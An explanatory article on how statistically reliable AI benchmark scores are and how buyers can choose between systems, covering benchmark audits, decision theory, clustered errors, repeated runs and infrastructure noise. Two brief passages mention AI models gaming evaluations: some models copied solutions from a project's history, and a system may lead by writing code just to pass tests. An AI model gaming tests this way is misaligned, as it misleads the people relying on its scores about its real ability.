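A repair that corrects errors in only one direction can also make a score less accurate. If a benchmark wrongly fails six results in every hundred and wrongly passes four, the score is two points too low. Removing only the false fails leaves it four points too high. OpenAI's first audit examined only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it was likely to miss false passes, as was the tau-bench review, which covered only failed runs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined fixes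 that had passed and found enough wrong ones to lower systems' success rates by 4.5 points on average.

Auditors can avoid this by testing the grader with work they know is wrong, as the *Veritas* team did. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes another tool, SWE-ABS, which generates plausible but wrong fixes and then writes new tests that reject them. In its second audit, OpenAI looked for weak tests, but only in the tasks its filter had flagged.

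OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome of its audit, because it sells systems that these benchmarks rank. The audit discredited SWE-Bench Pro, on which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had done badly. With GPT-5.5, Codex scored 31 points there, against 64 to 84 on other tests. In mid-June 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI published the audit, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a test called DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents. The Decoder reports that the change raised Codex from 65 points to 76, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73.

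This is a good reason to check the findings, but other people's work largely supports them. Artificial Analysis had acted first, for a different reason: some models copied the solution from the project's history. Both revisions of SWE-Bench Pro turned up many faulty tasks. Wang and colleagues' agent, which runs on a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, independently flagged the two tasks that OpenAI had singled out from SWE-bench Verified. A company's interest could still influence which benchmarks it audits and when it announces the results.

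Withheld tests don't remove the concern. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch AI has since started a series of benchmark reviews (Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), which buyers may find useful if they keep OpenAI's funding in mind. Audits can also go wrong without bias. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) identifies five kinds of technical failure that can produce an audit's conclusion without showing in the reported numbers.

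For a buyer, the hardest problem is the wait for a corrected benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, and V2 came out in October. FrontierMath's users waited a month after the warning for the corrected problems. Buyers who had to choose a system during these gaps knew that many tasks were faulty but had no better scores to use.

Removing faulty tasks from a benchmark helps sooner than rewriting them, because someone has to run every system again on a rewritten task. When tasks are only removed, a buyer who has the list of faulty tasks and each system's result on every task can recalculate the scores the same day. Removing 30% of the tasks makes the margin of error about a fifth wider, which is usually worth accepting to get rid of known errors. However, OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro didn't supply the list of faulty tasks.

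## The case for choosing the highest score anyway

If a buyer has to choose now and has only flawed scores to go on, decision theorists advise taking the system with the higher score, even if its lead isn't statistically significant. The buyer still has to pick a system when a significance test is inconclusive.

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a statistician who has to catch a train. Records of past journeys suggest that the downtown bus arrives in time on 70% of days and the crosstown bus on 67%. The difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.6), but the buses are otherwise alike, so the statistician should take the downtown one. Tossing a coin would ignore the little information available. The advice would be the same if the difference were half a percentage point.

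*The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) made this argument much earlier in health economics. It argues that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit (the value of its health gains minus its cost), whether or not the advantage is statistically significant. A blog post on the paper, *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, explains the reasoning. The service must fund one of the treatments and can't put off the decision. Patients lose as much when it wrongly rejects a treatment as when it wrongly adopts one, and it doesn't matter which treatment is current practice.

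The economist Charles Manski has developed the same idea for clinical trials since *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004). In *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* (2019), he argues that decision theory should replace hypothesis tests for choosing treatments, and that the ideas also apply outside medicine.

All of this work concerns medicine and public policy, and applying it to AI benchmarks is an inference. Vickers and colleagues come closest to the benchmark problem, because they write about how to choose between statistical models that predict disease. The mathematics is easy to apply to benchmarks, but some of the assumptions don't hold for them.

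### Expected loss

The expected loss of a choice is how much performance it gives up on average compared with choosing the truly better system. Take systems A and B again, where A leads by 3 points and the paired standard error is 1.73. Suppose the buyer had no view about the two systems beforehand, so that every true lead seemed equally plausible. After seeing the scores, the buyer's uncertainty about A's true lead follows a normal curve centred on 3 points with a standard deviation of 1.73. About 96% of that curve lies above zero, so A is better with a probability of about 96%. (The confidence interval alone doesn't give this probability. It needs the assumption about the buyer's starting view.)

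Choosing A costs nothing if A's true lead is positive. If the true lead is negative, the choice costs its full size. Averaging that cost over the part of the curve below zero gives

expected loss of choosing A = s × φ(d/s) − d × Φ(−d/s)

where d is the observed lead, s is its standard error, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. For A this is

1.73 × 0.0887 − 3 × 0.0415 ≈ 0.03 points

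B is better in about 4% of cases, and then by only 0.7 points on average. Choosing B would lose about 3.03 points.

The two expected losses always differ by exactly the observed lead. A larger standard error raises both of them by the same amount, so it can't reverse their order. This is the whole argument for ignoring significance, and it holds for any lead:

| Observed lead (standard error 1.73) | Probability that the leader is better | Expected loss, choosing the leader | Expected loss, choosing the other |
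|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 55% | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 1 point | 72% | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 3 points | 96% | 0.03 | 3.03 |

The standard error is still useful for deciding whether to test further. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of new information as the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it. Someone who knew the true lead would lose nothing, so the leader's expected loss in the table is also the most that further testing could be worth on average. For the 3-point lead, that is 0.03 points, so more tasks of the same kind are hardly worth running. For the 0.2-point lead, it is 0.59 points, which might justify another test if the system will handle a lot of work. Vickers and colleagues recommend choosing the option with the better estimate now and using the uncertainty to decide whether to collect more data for next time.

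### Maximum regret

Some buyers won't accept that every true lead is equally plausible, and on most benchmarks a 40-point lead between two recent systems is clearly less plausible than a small one. Manski's approach doesn't require any assumption about how plausible each lead is. For a given true lead, it calculates a decision rule's regret, which is how often the rule would pick the wrong system multiplied by the size of the lead. It repeats this for every possible true lead and judges the rule by its maximum regret.

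Suppose A is truly 1.3 points better and the standard error is again 1.73. Chance will put B ahead in about 23% of tests, so a buyer who always takes the higher score loses 0.23 × 1.3, or about 0.3 points on average. If the true lead were larger, mistakes would be rarer, and if it were smaller, they would cost less. The 0.3 points is therefore the worst case for this rule. Rules that wait for significance do worse:

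| Rule | Worst average loss |
|---|---|
| Take the system with the higher score | 0.3 points |
| Toss a coin unless the lead is significant | 0.9 points |
| Keep B unless A's lead is significant | 1.8 points |

The last rule does badly when A is truly 2.8 points better, because a lead of that size fails to reach significance in 62% of tests, and the buyer then stays with the weaker system.

*Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (Manski and Tetenov, 2020) reports the same sixfold difference in clinical trials. It uses the design of an early trial of lopinavir–ritonavir, a pair of antiviral drugs, in which 19 of 99 patients on the drugs died, compared with 25 of 100 on standard care. The trial's investigators concluded that the drugs had no benefit, because the difference in deaths wasn't significant.

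Manski and Tetenov calculated how often doctors would keep standard care after such a trial if a new drug really cut mortality from 25% to 20%. Doctors who required significance would keep it after 86.8% of trials, compared with 21.2% for doctors who chose the treatment with the better average. With 100 patients per treatment, the maximum regret was 7.1 deaths per hundred patients for the significance rule and 1.2 for choosing the better average. The significance rule would need 4,000 patients per treatment to bring its maximum regret down to about 1.2.

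The much larger Recovery trial later found that lopinavir–ritonavir didn't reduce deaths, so the better average in the small trial was probably luck. This doesn't refute the rule, which is only meant to do better over many decisions. But a buyer should expect some of the score differences they act on to disappear with more testing.

Vickers and colleagues show how many patients it can take to establish a significant difference between two models. In their invented example, a model for predicting prostate cancer would spare 9 men in every 100 a biopsy, compared with testing everyone. With 600 patients, this benefit narrowly misses significance. If two such models differed by half that much, showing that one was better would take 10,000 to 12,000 patients.

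Some theory supports this result. In *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, Stoye (2009) derived the rules that minimize maximum regret. These are often close to "choose the higher average", but they can differ a lot in small samples and in certain designs. According to Manski and Tetenov, Stoye proved that choosing the higher average is exactly optimal for yes-or-no outcomes with equal numbers in each group. Pass-or-fail results on equal numbers of tasks nearly fit that description, except that AI systems usually attempt the same tasks, while each group in a trial has different patients.

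One objection to judging rules by their average loss is that an average can hide the risk of a large loss. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) gives the example of a trial with 100 successes and 99 failures, where following the rule means treating everyone. If one success had been a failure, it would mean treating no one. A decision that depends on one result has a real chance of being badly wrong. The paper therefore penalises large losses more heavily, which leads to rules that give the treatment to only a fraction of people. A buyer could do something similar by sending some jobs to each system. But if the buyer can run only one, the objection is no reason to choose the lower-scoring system, because that choice is even more likely to be badly wrong.

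### When the higher score is the wrong choice

The argument assumes that the systems cost the same, that neither is a favoured default, that the benchmark's errors don't favour either system, and that the benchmark measures what the buyer wants. In most real purchases, at least one of these assumptions is false.

If A costs more than B, its lead has to be worth the extra price. In *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, Gelman (2024) says that a buyer with no starting view should adopt the new option if its estimated benefit exceeds its cost. A's 3-point lead is enough if the extra price is worth two points of performance to the buyer, but B is the better buy if it is worth four. The buyer still doesn't need the standard error to decide.

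It does play a part for a buyer who expected the systems to be similar. Suppose the buyer's starting view was a normal curve centred on no difference, with a standard deviation of σ₀. The lead then has to exceed

cost × (1 + s²/σ₀²)

If σ₀ is 2 points and the cost is worth 2 points, the lead would have to be 3.5 points, so A's 3-point lead would no longer be enough. If the cost is zero, the threshold is zero, however sceptical the buyer is.

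A buyer may already favour B because of good evidence from before the test, such as a year of using it. This evidence should count, but it has to be fairly strong to outweigh the scores. If the buyer's earlier estimate of B's lead had a standard deviation of 2 points, that estimate would have to be above 4 points for B to remain the better choice after A's 3-point win.

A mistaken switch may also do more harm than a mistaken decision to stay, because staff have learned to catch B's errors. This can justify requiring a larger lead. With A's 3-point lead, B becomes the better choice only if the buyer weighs losses from a mistaken switch more than about a hundred times as heavily as losses from mistakenly staying. With a 1-point lead, the threshold is a little over four times. A 5% significance test applies the same strict standard to every buyer, whatever the consequences of a mistake. Manski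 and Tetenov accept that putting the burden of proof on a new treatment can be reasonable when the standard one is known to work well, but they reject this for COVID-19 because standard care in 2020 had no such record. A buyer choosing between two unfamiliar systems likewise has no reason to favor one as the default.

Someone who can wait has a third option that isn't in the argument. A company whose present system works tolerably well can keep it for a month while others correct the benchmark, accepting worse performance in the meantime.

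Choosing the highest score can be a mistake when a benchmark's errors favour one system. Suppose A leads B by about three points, but the tests wrongly fail some of B's correct results because B tends to name its functions differently from the original developers. If this lowers B's score by four points, B is really ahead by about one point, and someone who chooses the higher score picks the wrong system.

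More often, the buyer knows that the grading is unreliable but not which system it helps. If the unequal error is as likely to favour A as B, A remains the better choice, but a much less certain one. With an unequal error whose standard deviation is 3 points, the total uncertainty is

√(1.73² + 3²) ≈ 3.46 points

The probability that A is better falls from 96% to 81%, and the expected loss of choosing it rises from 0.03 to 0.37 points. Most of that loss would remain even with unlimited tasks. *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data* (Stoye, 2007) found a similar limit for experiments in which some outcomes are missing. Beyond a certain sample size, more observations don't help someone minimising maximum regret, because they can't show what the missing outcomes were.

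**The benchmark may measure something other than the buyer's work.** If only half of A's 3-point lead carries over to that work, A is still the better choice by 1.5 points. If none of it carries over, the score is no reason to choose either system. If A got its lead through a habit that hurts in practice, such as writing code just to pass tests, the buyer should choose B.

Combining several benchmarks can come closer to measuring what the buyer wants. Manski and Tetenov suggest that doctors combine survival, time in hospital and side effects into one measure, weighted by how much each matters to patients, and then choose the treatment with the best average. The same method gives a more useful answer for Miller's two invented models than the significance tests did. Galleon led by 2.5 points on mathematics and Dreadnought by 3.1 on Python coding. For a buyer whose work is half mathematics and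 half coding, Dreadnought's weighted average is 0.3 points higher. Galleon is better only if more than about 55% of the work is mathematics. The significance tests favoured Galleon mainly because the mathematics benchmark has far more questions, which is unrelated to the buyer's needs.

### The optimizer's curse

The system with the highest score may be the best one even if that score is a poor forecast of how well it will do. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if each estimate on its own is unbiased.

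Suppose ten systems can all truly do 73% of the tasks, and each score has an independent standard error of 1.9 points. Luck will put some scores above 73% and others below it, and the buyer picks whichever was luckiest. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is

1.54 × 1.9 ≈ 2.9 points too high

The buyer expects 75.9% and gets 73%. This gap grows with the number of systems compared, from 1.1 points for the better of two to 4.3 for the best of fifty.

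Real leaderboards usually test every system on the same tasks. This makes the excess smaller, because picking the top score doesn't select for luck that all the systems share. If every pair of systems had a correlation of 0.61, as A and B do, the excess for ten systems would be about 1.8 points instead of 2.9.

It also shrinks when the systems really differ, because the best one then needs less luck to come first. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were equal steps apart. The original paper understated the disappointment for most step sizes because of a programming error, and Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives the right figures. In points, for a standard error of 1.9, they are:

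| True gap between neighbours | Best option chosen | Average excess of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33% (all equal) | 1.6 points |
| 1.9 points | 73% | 1.0 point |
| 3.8 points | 92% | 0.4 points |
| 5.7 points | 98% | 0.1 points |

Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse doesn't mean the optimizer is choosing badly. In the example of ten equal systems, the buyer loses nothing by picking the luckiest one, since the others are no better. The harm comes from plans that rely on the score. A company that gives the system 10,000 jobs a month would prepare for 2,410 failures and get 2,700. If the system was worth buying only at a success rate of 75% or more, the company should have bought nothing.

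### Shrinking scores toward the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start from a reasonable view of how much the options truly differ and then adjust each estimate with Bayes' rule. For a leaderboard, this means moving every score part of the way towards the group's average:

adjusted score = average + w × (score − average)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of a score and τ is the standard deviation of the systems' true success rates. Nobody observes τ directly, but if the errors are independent, the variance of the published scores is roughly τ² + s², so subtracting s² gives an estimate of τ².

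Suppose ten systems average 73%, the top one scores 76%, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Their variance is 5.76, of which chance accounts for 1.9², or 3.61. The remaining 2.15 comes from true differences, so w, their share of the variance, is 2.15/5.76, or 0.37. The adjusted forecast for the top system is 73 + 0.37 × 3, or about 74.1%. If the scores had a standard deviation of 6 points instead, w would be 0.90 and the adjustment would hardly matter.

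The result depends on which systems are in the group. A new system's score, if the system comes from a leading company, shouldn't move towards an average that includes models from two years ago, because nobody would have expected the system to resemble them. With only a few systems, the estimate of τ is also very rough.

When every score has the same standard error, shrinking moves them all toward the group average by the same proportion and leaves the order unchanged, so a buyer who wants only the best system can skip the calculation. When the standard errors differ, shrinking can change the order. Suppose A's 76% comes from 500 tasks, and a third system, C, scores 80% on 50 tasks of the same kind. The standard errors are 1.9 and 5.7 points. If the group averages 73% and true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, A's adjusted score is 75.1% and C's is 74.5%, so A is the better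 choice despite its lower raw score. Without assuming any starting view, Masten (2023), in *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments*, also found that choosing the highest average performs poorly when some options have far more data than others.

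## How large a lead must be before chance cannot explain it

The standard error of 1.73 points for A's lead assumes 500 unrelated tasks, one run of each system under the same conditions, and no other systems in the comparison. Few real comparisons meet all these assumptions. When one fails, the true margin of error is usually wider than the simple calculation gives, although repeated runs can make it narrower.

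### The number of tasks

A and B got different results on 75 of the 500 tasks, or 15%. In a paired comparison, the standard error depends mainly on this disagreement rate and the number of tasks:

standard error of the lead = √((disagreement rate − lead²) / number of tasks)

The same formula shows how many tasks a test needs. A lead is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true lead is exactly that large, chance will push the observed lead below the threshold in half of all tests. A true lead of 2.80 standard errors reaches significance in 80% of tests, which statisticians call 80% power. For a true lead of three points, that takes

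2.80² × (0.15 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 1,300 tasks

With 500 tasks, a test would detect a true three-point lead only about 41% of the time. Other sizes of benchmark give these figures, again with 15% disagreement:

| Tasks | Smallest observed lead that is significant | True lead detected in 80% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4 points | 10.4 points |
| 200 | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |
| 500 | 3.4 points | 4.8 points |
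| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |

Miller suggests, from a similar calculation, that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. Agent benchmarks are often much smaller, because each task needs its own working environment. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and Terminal-Bench has had fewer than 100, so a single run of either cannot reliably detect the two- or three-point leads that often separate the top systems.

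The 15% is an assumption that can be checked against *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models task by task across many benchmarks. On most benchmarks, the variance of the differences between two models with similar scores was close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. That is about 15% for systems that pass 82% of tasks. For systems near 50% it is 25%, and detecting a three-point lead would take nearly 2,200 tasks. Near 90% it is 9%, and just under 800 tasks would be enough.

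Wang's rule also means that the standard error of a lead is usually about the same as the standard error of one system's score, so a reader who sees only the two totals can estimate it. For A and B, the estimate is 1.9 points, which is much closer to the paired result of 1.73 than the unpaired formula's 2.76 is. The rule has exceptions, so task-by-task results are better when they are available.

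### Small benchmarks

The usual formula for a confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages follow a normal curve given enough observations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred tasks. The formula fails most clearly when a system passes every task. It then gives a standard error of zero, as if 20 passes out of 20 proved that the system never fails. With 19 passes out of 20, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%.

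Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks for systems whose true success rates they knew. With 100 tasks, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The bootstrap did poorly too. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for k passes out of n tasks is

(k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 / (n + 3.84) × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)

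For 19 passes out of 20, this gives 76% to 99%, and for 20 out of 20 it gives 84% to 100%. For A's 380 passes out of 500, it gives 72.1% to 79.5%, almost the same as the usual formula's 72.3% to 79.7%. Standard software calculates both, so there is no reason to keep using the usual formula on small benchmarks. But at 100 tasks the usual formula's error is modest, and the simulation included many systems with success rates near 0% or 100%, where that formula is least accurate.

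Comparisons between two systems have the same problem. If two systems get different results on 15 of 100 tasks, only those 15 tasks help show which is better. If the systems are equally good, each of those tasks is as likely to favour one as the other. An 11–4 split gives a seven-point lead, but a split at least that uneven happens by chance 12% of the time. The lead must reach nine points, a 12–3 split, before that probability falls below 5% (to 3.5%). This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Chandrahas's software uses when two systems differ on fewer than 25 tasks.

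### Related tasks

Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage of text. A system that misreads the passage may fail all of them, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The clustered standard error allows for this:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here n is the number of tasks, sᵢ and sⱼ are the results on two different tasks from the same group, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every such pair, counted in both orders. If results within a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the system passes every task or fails every task in each group, each group counts as a single task.

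Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio shows how many unrelated questions would give the same precision:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
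| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

A lead needs the same correction, and it can change the conclusion. In Miller's comparison of two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, Dreadnought led by 2.7 points on MGSM. The confidence interval for that lead, which allowed for some questions being translations of others, ran from −0.7 to +6.1 and so included zero. If Miller had treated the 2,500 questions as unrelated, the interval would have run from about +0.7 to +4.7, and the lead would have looked significant.

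The size of the effect depends on the number of tasks per group, m, and on the correlation between results in the same group, ρ. For groups of equal size, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Qiu (2026) measured this on two benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, contains many versions of each school mathematics problem, made from a template by changing the names and numbers. Its ρ was about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide as before, and only 51% of them contained the score for the whole pool.

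On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects, ρ was only about 0.03, but the groups are large enough for it to matter. With an average of 42 tasks per project, the formula gives a standard error about 1.5 times the ordinary one. This larger error applies to someone whose own code is in none of the 12 projects. The correction for a lead is probably smaller. Qiu found that much of the correlation came from some projects having harder tasks, and a paired comparison largely cancels differences in difficulty.

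A company writing its own test should therefore take tasks from as many sources as it can. By Qiu's estimate, 40 tasks from two projects give only about as much information as 26 chosen at random from all 12 projects. Better analysis can't fully make up for having too few sources. When Qiu calculated intervals by resampling whole projects, only 53% of them contained the true score with two projects. With one project, none did, because a single project gives no information about how projects differ. When the ordinary interval was instead widened using a value of ρ from other systems' earlier results, about 94% to 95% of intervals contained the true score.

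### Repeated runs

Miller splits the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, into two parts:

variance of the score = (between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / n

Here K is the number of runs per task. Between-task variance comes from some tasks being harder than others, and within-task variance comes from the system being inconsistent on the same task. Extra runs reduce only the within-task variance. In Miller's example, the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the tasks, which makes the within-task variance twice the between-task variance. Two runs per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

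Repeated runs usually help more with a lead than with a single score. If both systems find the same tasks hard, the between-task differences mostly cancel and the remaining variance comes largely from inconsistent answers. Wang found this pattern on most benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from varying answers, which makes it less than a fifth of the variance. If a fifth of the variance in A's lead came from the choice of tasks, five runs of each system would reduce the standard error to

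1.73 × √(0.2 + 0.8/5) ≈ 1.04 points

The margin of error on A's three-point lead would fall from 3.4 points to 2.0, so the lead would be clearly significant. Even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of 0.77 points. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has only 164 questions, pairing and repeated runs together reduce the smallest significant lead from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much agents' scores vary on SWE-bench Verified. It tested all 12 combinations of three open models, two agent programs and two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word), running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten scores exceeded the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points.

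Small differences early in a run can decide the outcome. On one Django task, two runs of the same model began with 93 identical tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce one at a time. One run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place, and failed. The other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

Both runs used a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable. But the scores varied at least as much at zero as at the recommended temperatures, because hardware and software introduce small numerical differences. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the system being tested and may only turn within-task variance, which repeated runs can reduce, into between-task variance, which they can't. Wang found such a shift on CRUXEval, a coding benchmark, where the total variance was similar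 at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8.

When a system attempts each task once, the usual formula for the standard error already includes both the variance between tasks and the variance between runs, so adding the spread between runs to the interval would count it twice. For one of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, with a success rate of 34.4%, the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, and the 1.5-point standard deviation between runs accounts for about half of the variance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends that reports on agents include the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks and not from inconsistency between runs.

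Two mistakes make intervals from repeated runs too narrow. One is counting five runs of 500 tasks as 2,500 separate tasks, although the five results on each task are closely related. The other is calculating the interval only from the spread between runs, which ignores the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's intervals for the second mistake, so a reader who sees "±1" on a leaderboard should check which sources of uncertainty it includes.

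### These tasks or tasks like them

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on the exact tasks in a benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and performance on similar tasks "generalized accuracy". An interval that leaves out the choice of tasks is correct for benchmark accuracy, but generalized accuracy needs a wider one.

Two systems can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose A led by only 1.7 points after five runs of each system, with the same division of variance as before. The margin would be about 1.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.0 points for generalized accuracy, so the result would establish that A is better on these 500 tasks but not on similar tasks. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ in this way on GPQA-Diamond, a set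 of difficult science questions.

Bjarnason and colleagues advise running each agent repeatedly. They calculate that when the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. Those runs would establish an improvement only on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so a buyer who wants to know about other software tasks also needs to test the agents on more tasks.

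NIST tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, and compared ways of calculating the intervals. The simple formula gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Repeated runs made them narrower.

A generalized linear mixed model made them even narrower. It analyses all the results together and estimates an ability for each system and a difficulty for each question, much like the Rasch model that auditors use to find faulty questions. It treats the difficulties as a random sample from a wider population, so it can estimate how a system would do on new questions. The added precision depends on assumptions about how difficulty varies and how it affects the systems. Analysts can check some of these assumptions against the results, but the paired calculation is usually enough for a buyer who only wants to compare two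 systems.

A tester can also use the mixed model to decide whether to add runs or questions. Models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. On the table problems, their performance varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions than it did on the logical arguments. Extra questions would therefore improve precision more on the table problems, and extra runs more on the logical arguments.

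### The test set-up

An agent's score also depends on the computers that run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that ran the same Claude model and agent program on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six settings for computing resources. The strictest setting stopped any task that exceeded its recommended memory, even for a moment. With no resource limit, the score was six points higher than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

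Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Failures caused by the test system fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Beyond that amount, the agent could use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software packages, and the score rose by almost four points. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the usual amount raised the score by 1.5 points.

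Running both systems on the same computers removes much of this error from their lead, but not all of it. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard tools, which uses up the memory under a strict limit. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less. A strict limit therefore favours the models that use less memory, while a loose one lets both approaches work.

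When companies publish scores from their own computers, the differences between set-ups add to the uncertainty. Across moderate resource limits, Anthropic's scores varied by just under two points. If each company's set-up shifts its score by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of A's lead becomes

√(1.73² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.23 points

and the margin grows from 3.4 points to 4.4. More tasks would reduce only the 1.73.

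Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below three points unless the set-ups are known and match. That is a sensible minimum, but a larger lead on Terminal-Bench can still be luck. Anthropic puts the ordinary confidence intervals at one to two points, which is too narrow to account for the choice of tasks on a benchmark with fewer than 100 of them. If two systems each attempt 100 tasks once and their results differ on 15 of them, a lead has to exceed seven points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, even when the computers are identical.

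The benchmark's maintainers have since partly corrected the problem. For version 2.1, released in May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) lists eight tasks whose resource limits were too tight for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Version 4.0 sets the limits using Anthropic's method and gives every task eight hours. Terminal-Bench reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, although Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. Testers must now rerun every system whenever the first part of the version number changes.

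The agent program and the company hosting the model can matter even more. According to Epoch AI, changing the agent program moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. Hosting companies sometimes cut responses short or refused requests during busy periods, and Epoch AI's test counted these as failures. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between two ways of connecting to its model. These effects are sources of error, but they are also differences between the systems a buyer can choose, so the most useful score is for the combination of model, agent program and host the buyer would use.

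*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines how prompts and automated judges also affect scores. If every task uses the same prompt and judge, adding tasks narrows the ordinary interval but doesn't reduce the effect of that prompt and judge. An apparent effect of a prompt can also be due to chance. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one OpenAI model on GPQA-Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences weren't statistically significant, and scores varied by similar amounts when the settings stayed the same.

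### Many comparisons

A table of nine systems contains 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about two significant differences on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 500 tasks and two systems that disagree on 15% of them, this raises the lead needed for significance from 3.4 points to 4.7 for eight comparisons and 5.5 for all 36.

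The number of comparisons to correct for depends on the claim. A buyer who settled on two candidates before looking at their scores makes one comparison and needs no correction. Showing that the top system beats each of the other eight takes eight comparisons, and defending the whole ranking takes 36.

Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine models on MMLU tested the whole ranking. It used Holm's method, which is less strict than dividing by 36 throughout. The method multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35 and so on, and stops declaring differences significant once a result exceeds 0.05. These are the three gaps between neighbours that failed:

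| Higher model | Lower model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 points |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 point |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points |

The other five gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6.2 points. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so even gaps of about one point were close to the threshold. Without the correction, the unpaired formula gives p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03 for the three gaps that failed, so all three would have passed.

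The three failures may also reflect missing data. Only the models' overall scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests and describes the count of three as an upper limit. If Wang's rule holds for MMLU, the paired standard errors would be about 0.25 to 0.4 points. All three gaps would then exceed three standard errors and remain significant after the correction.

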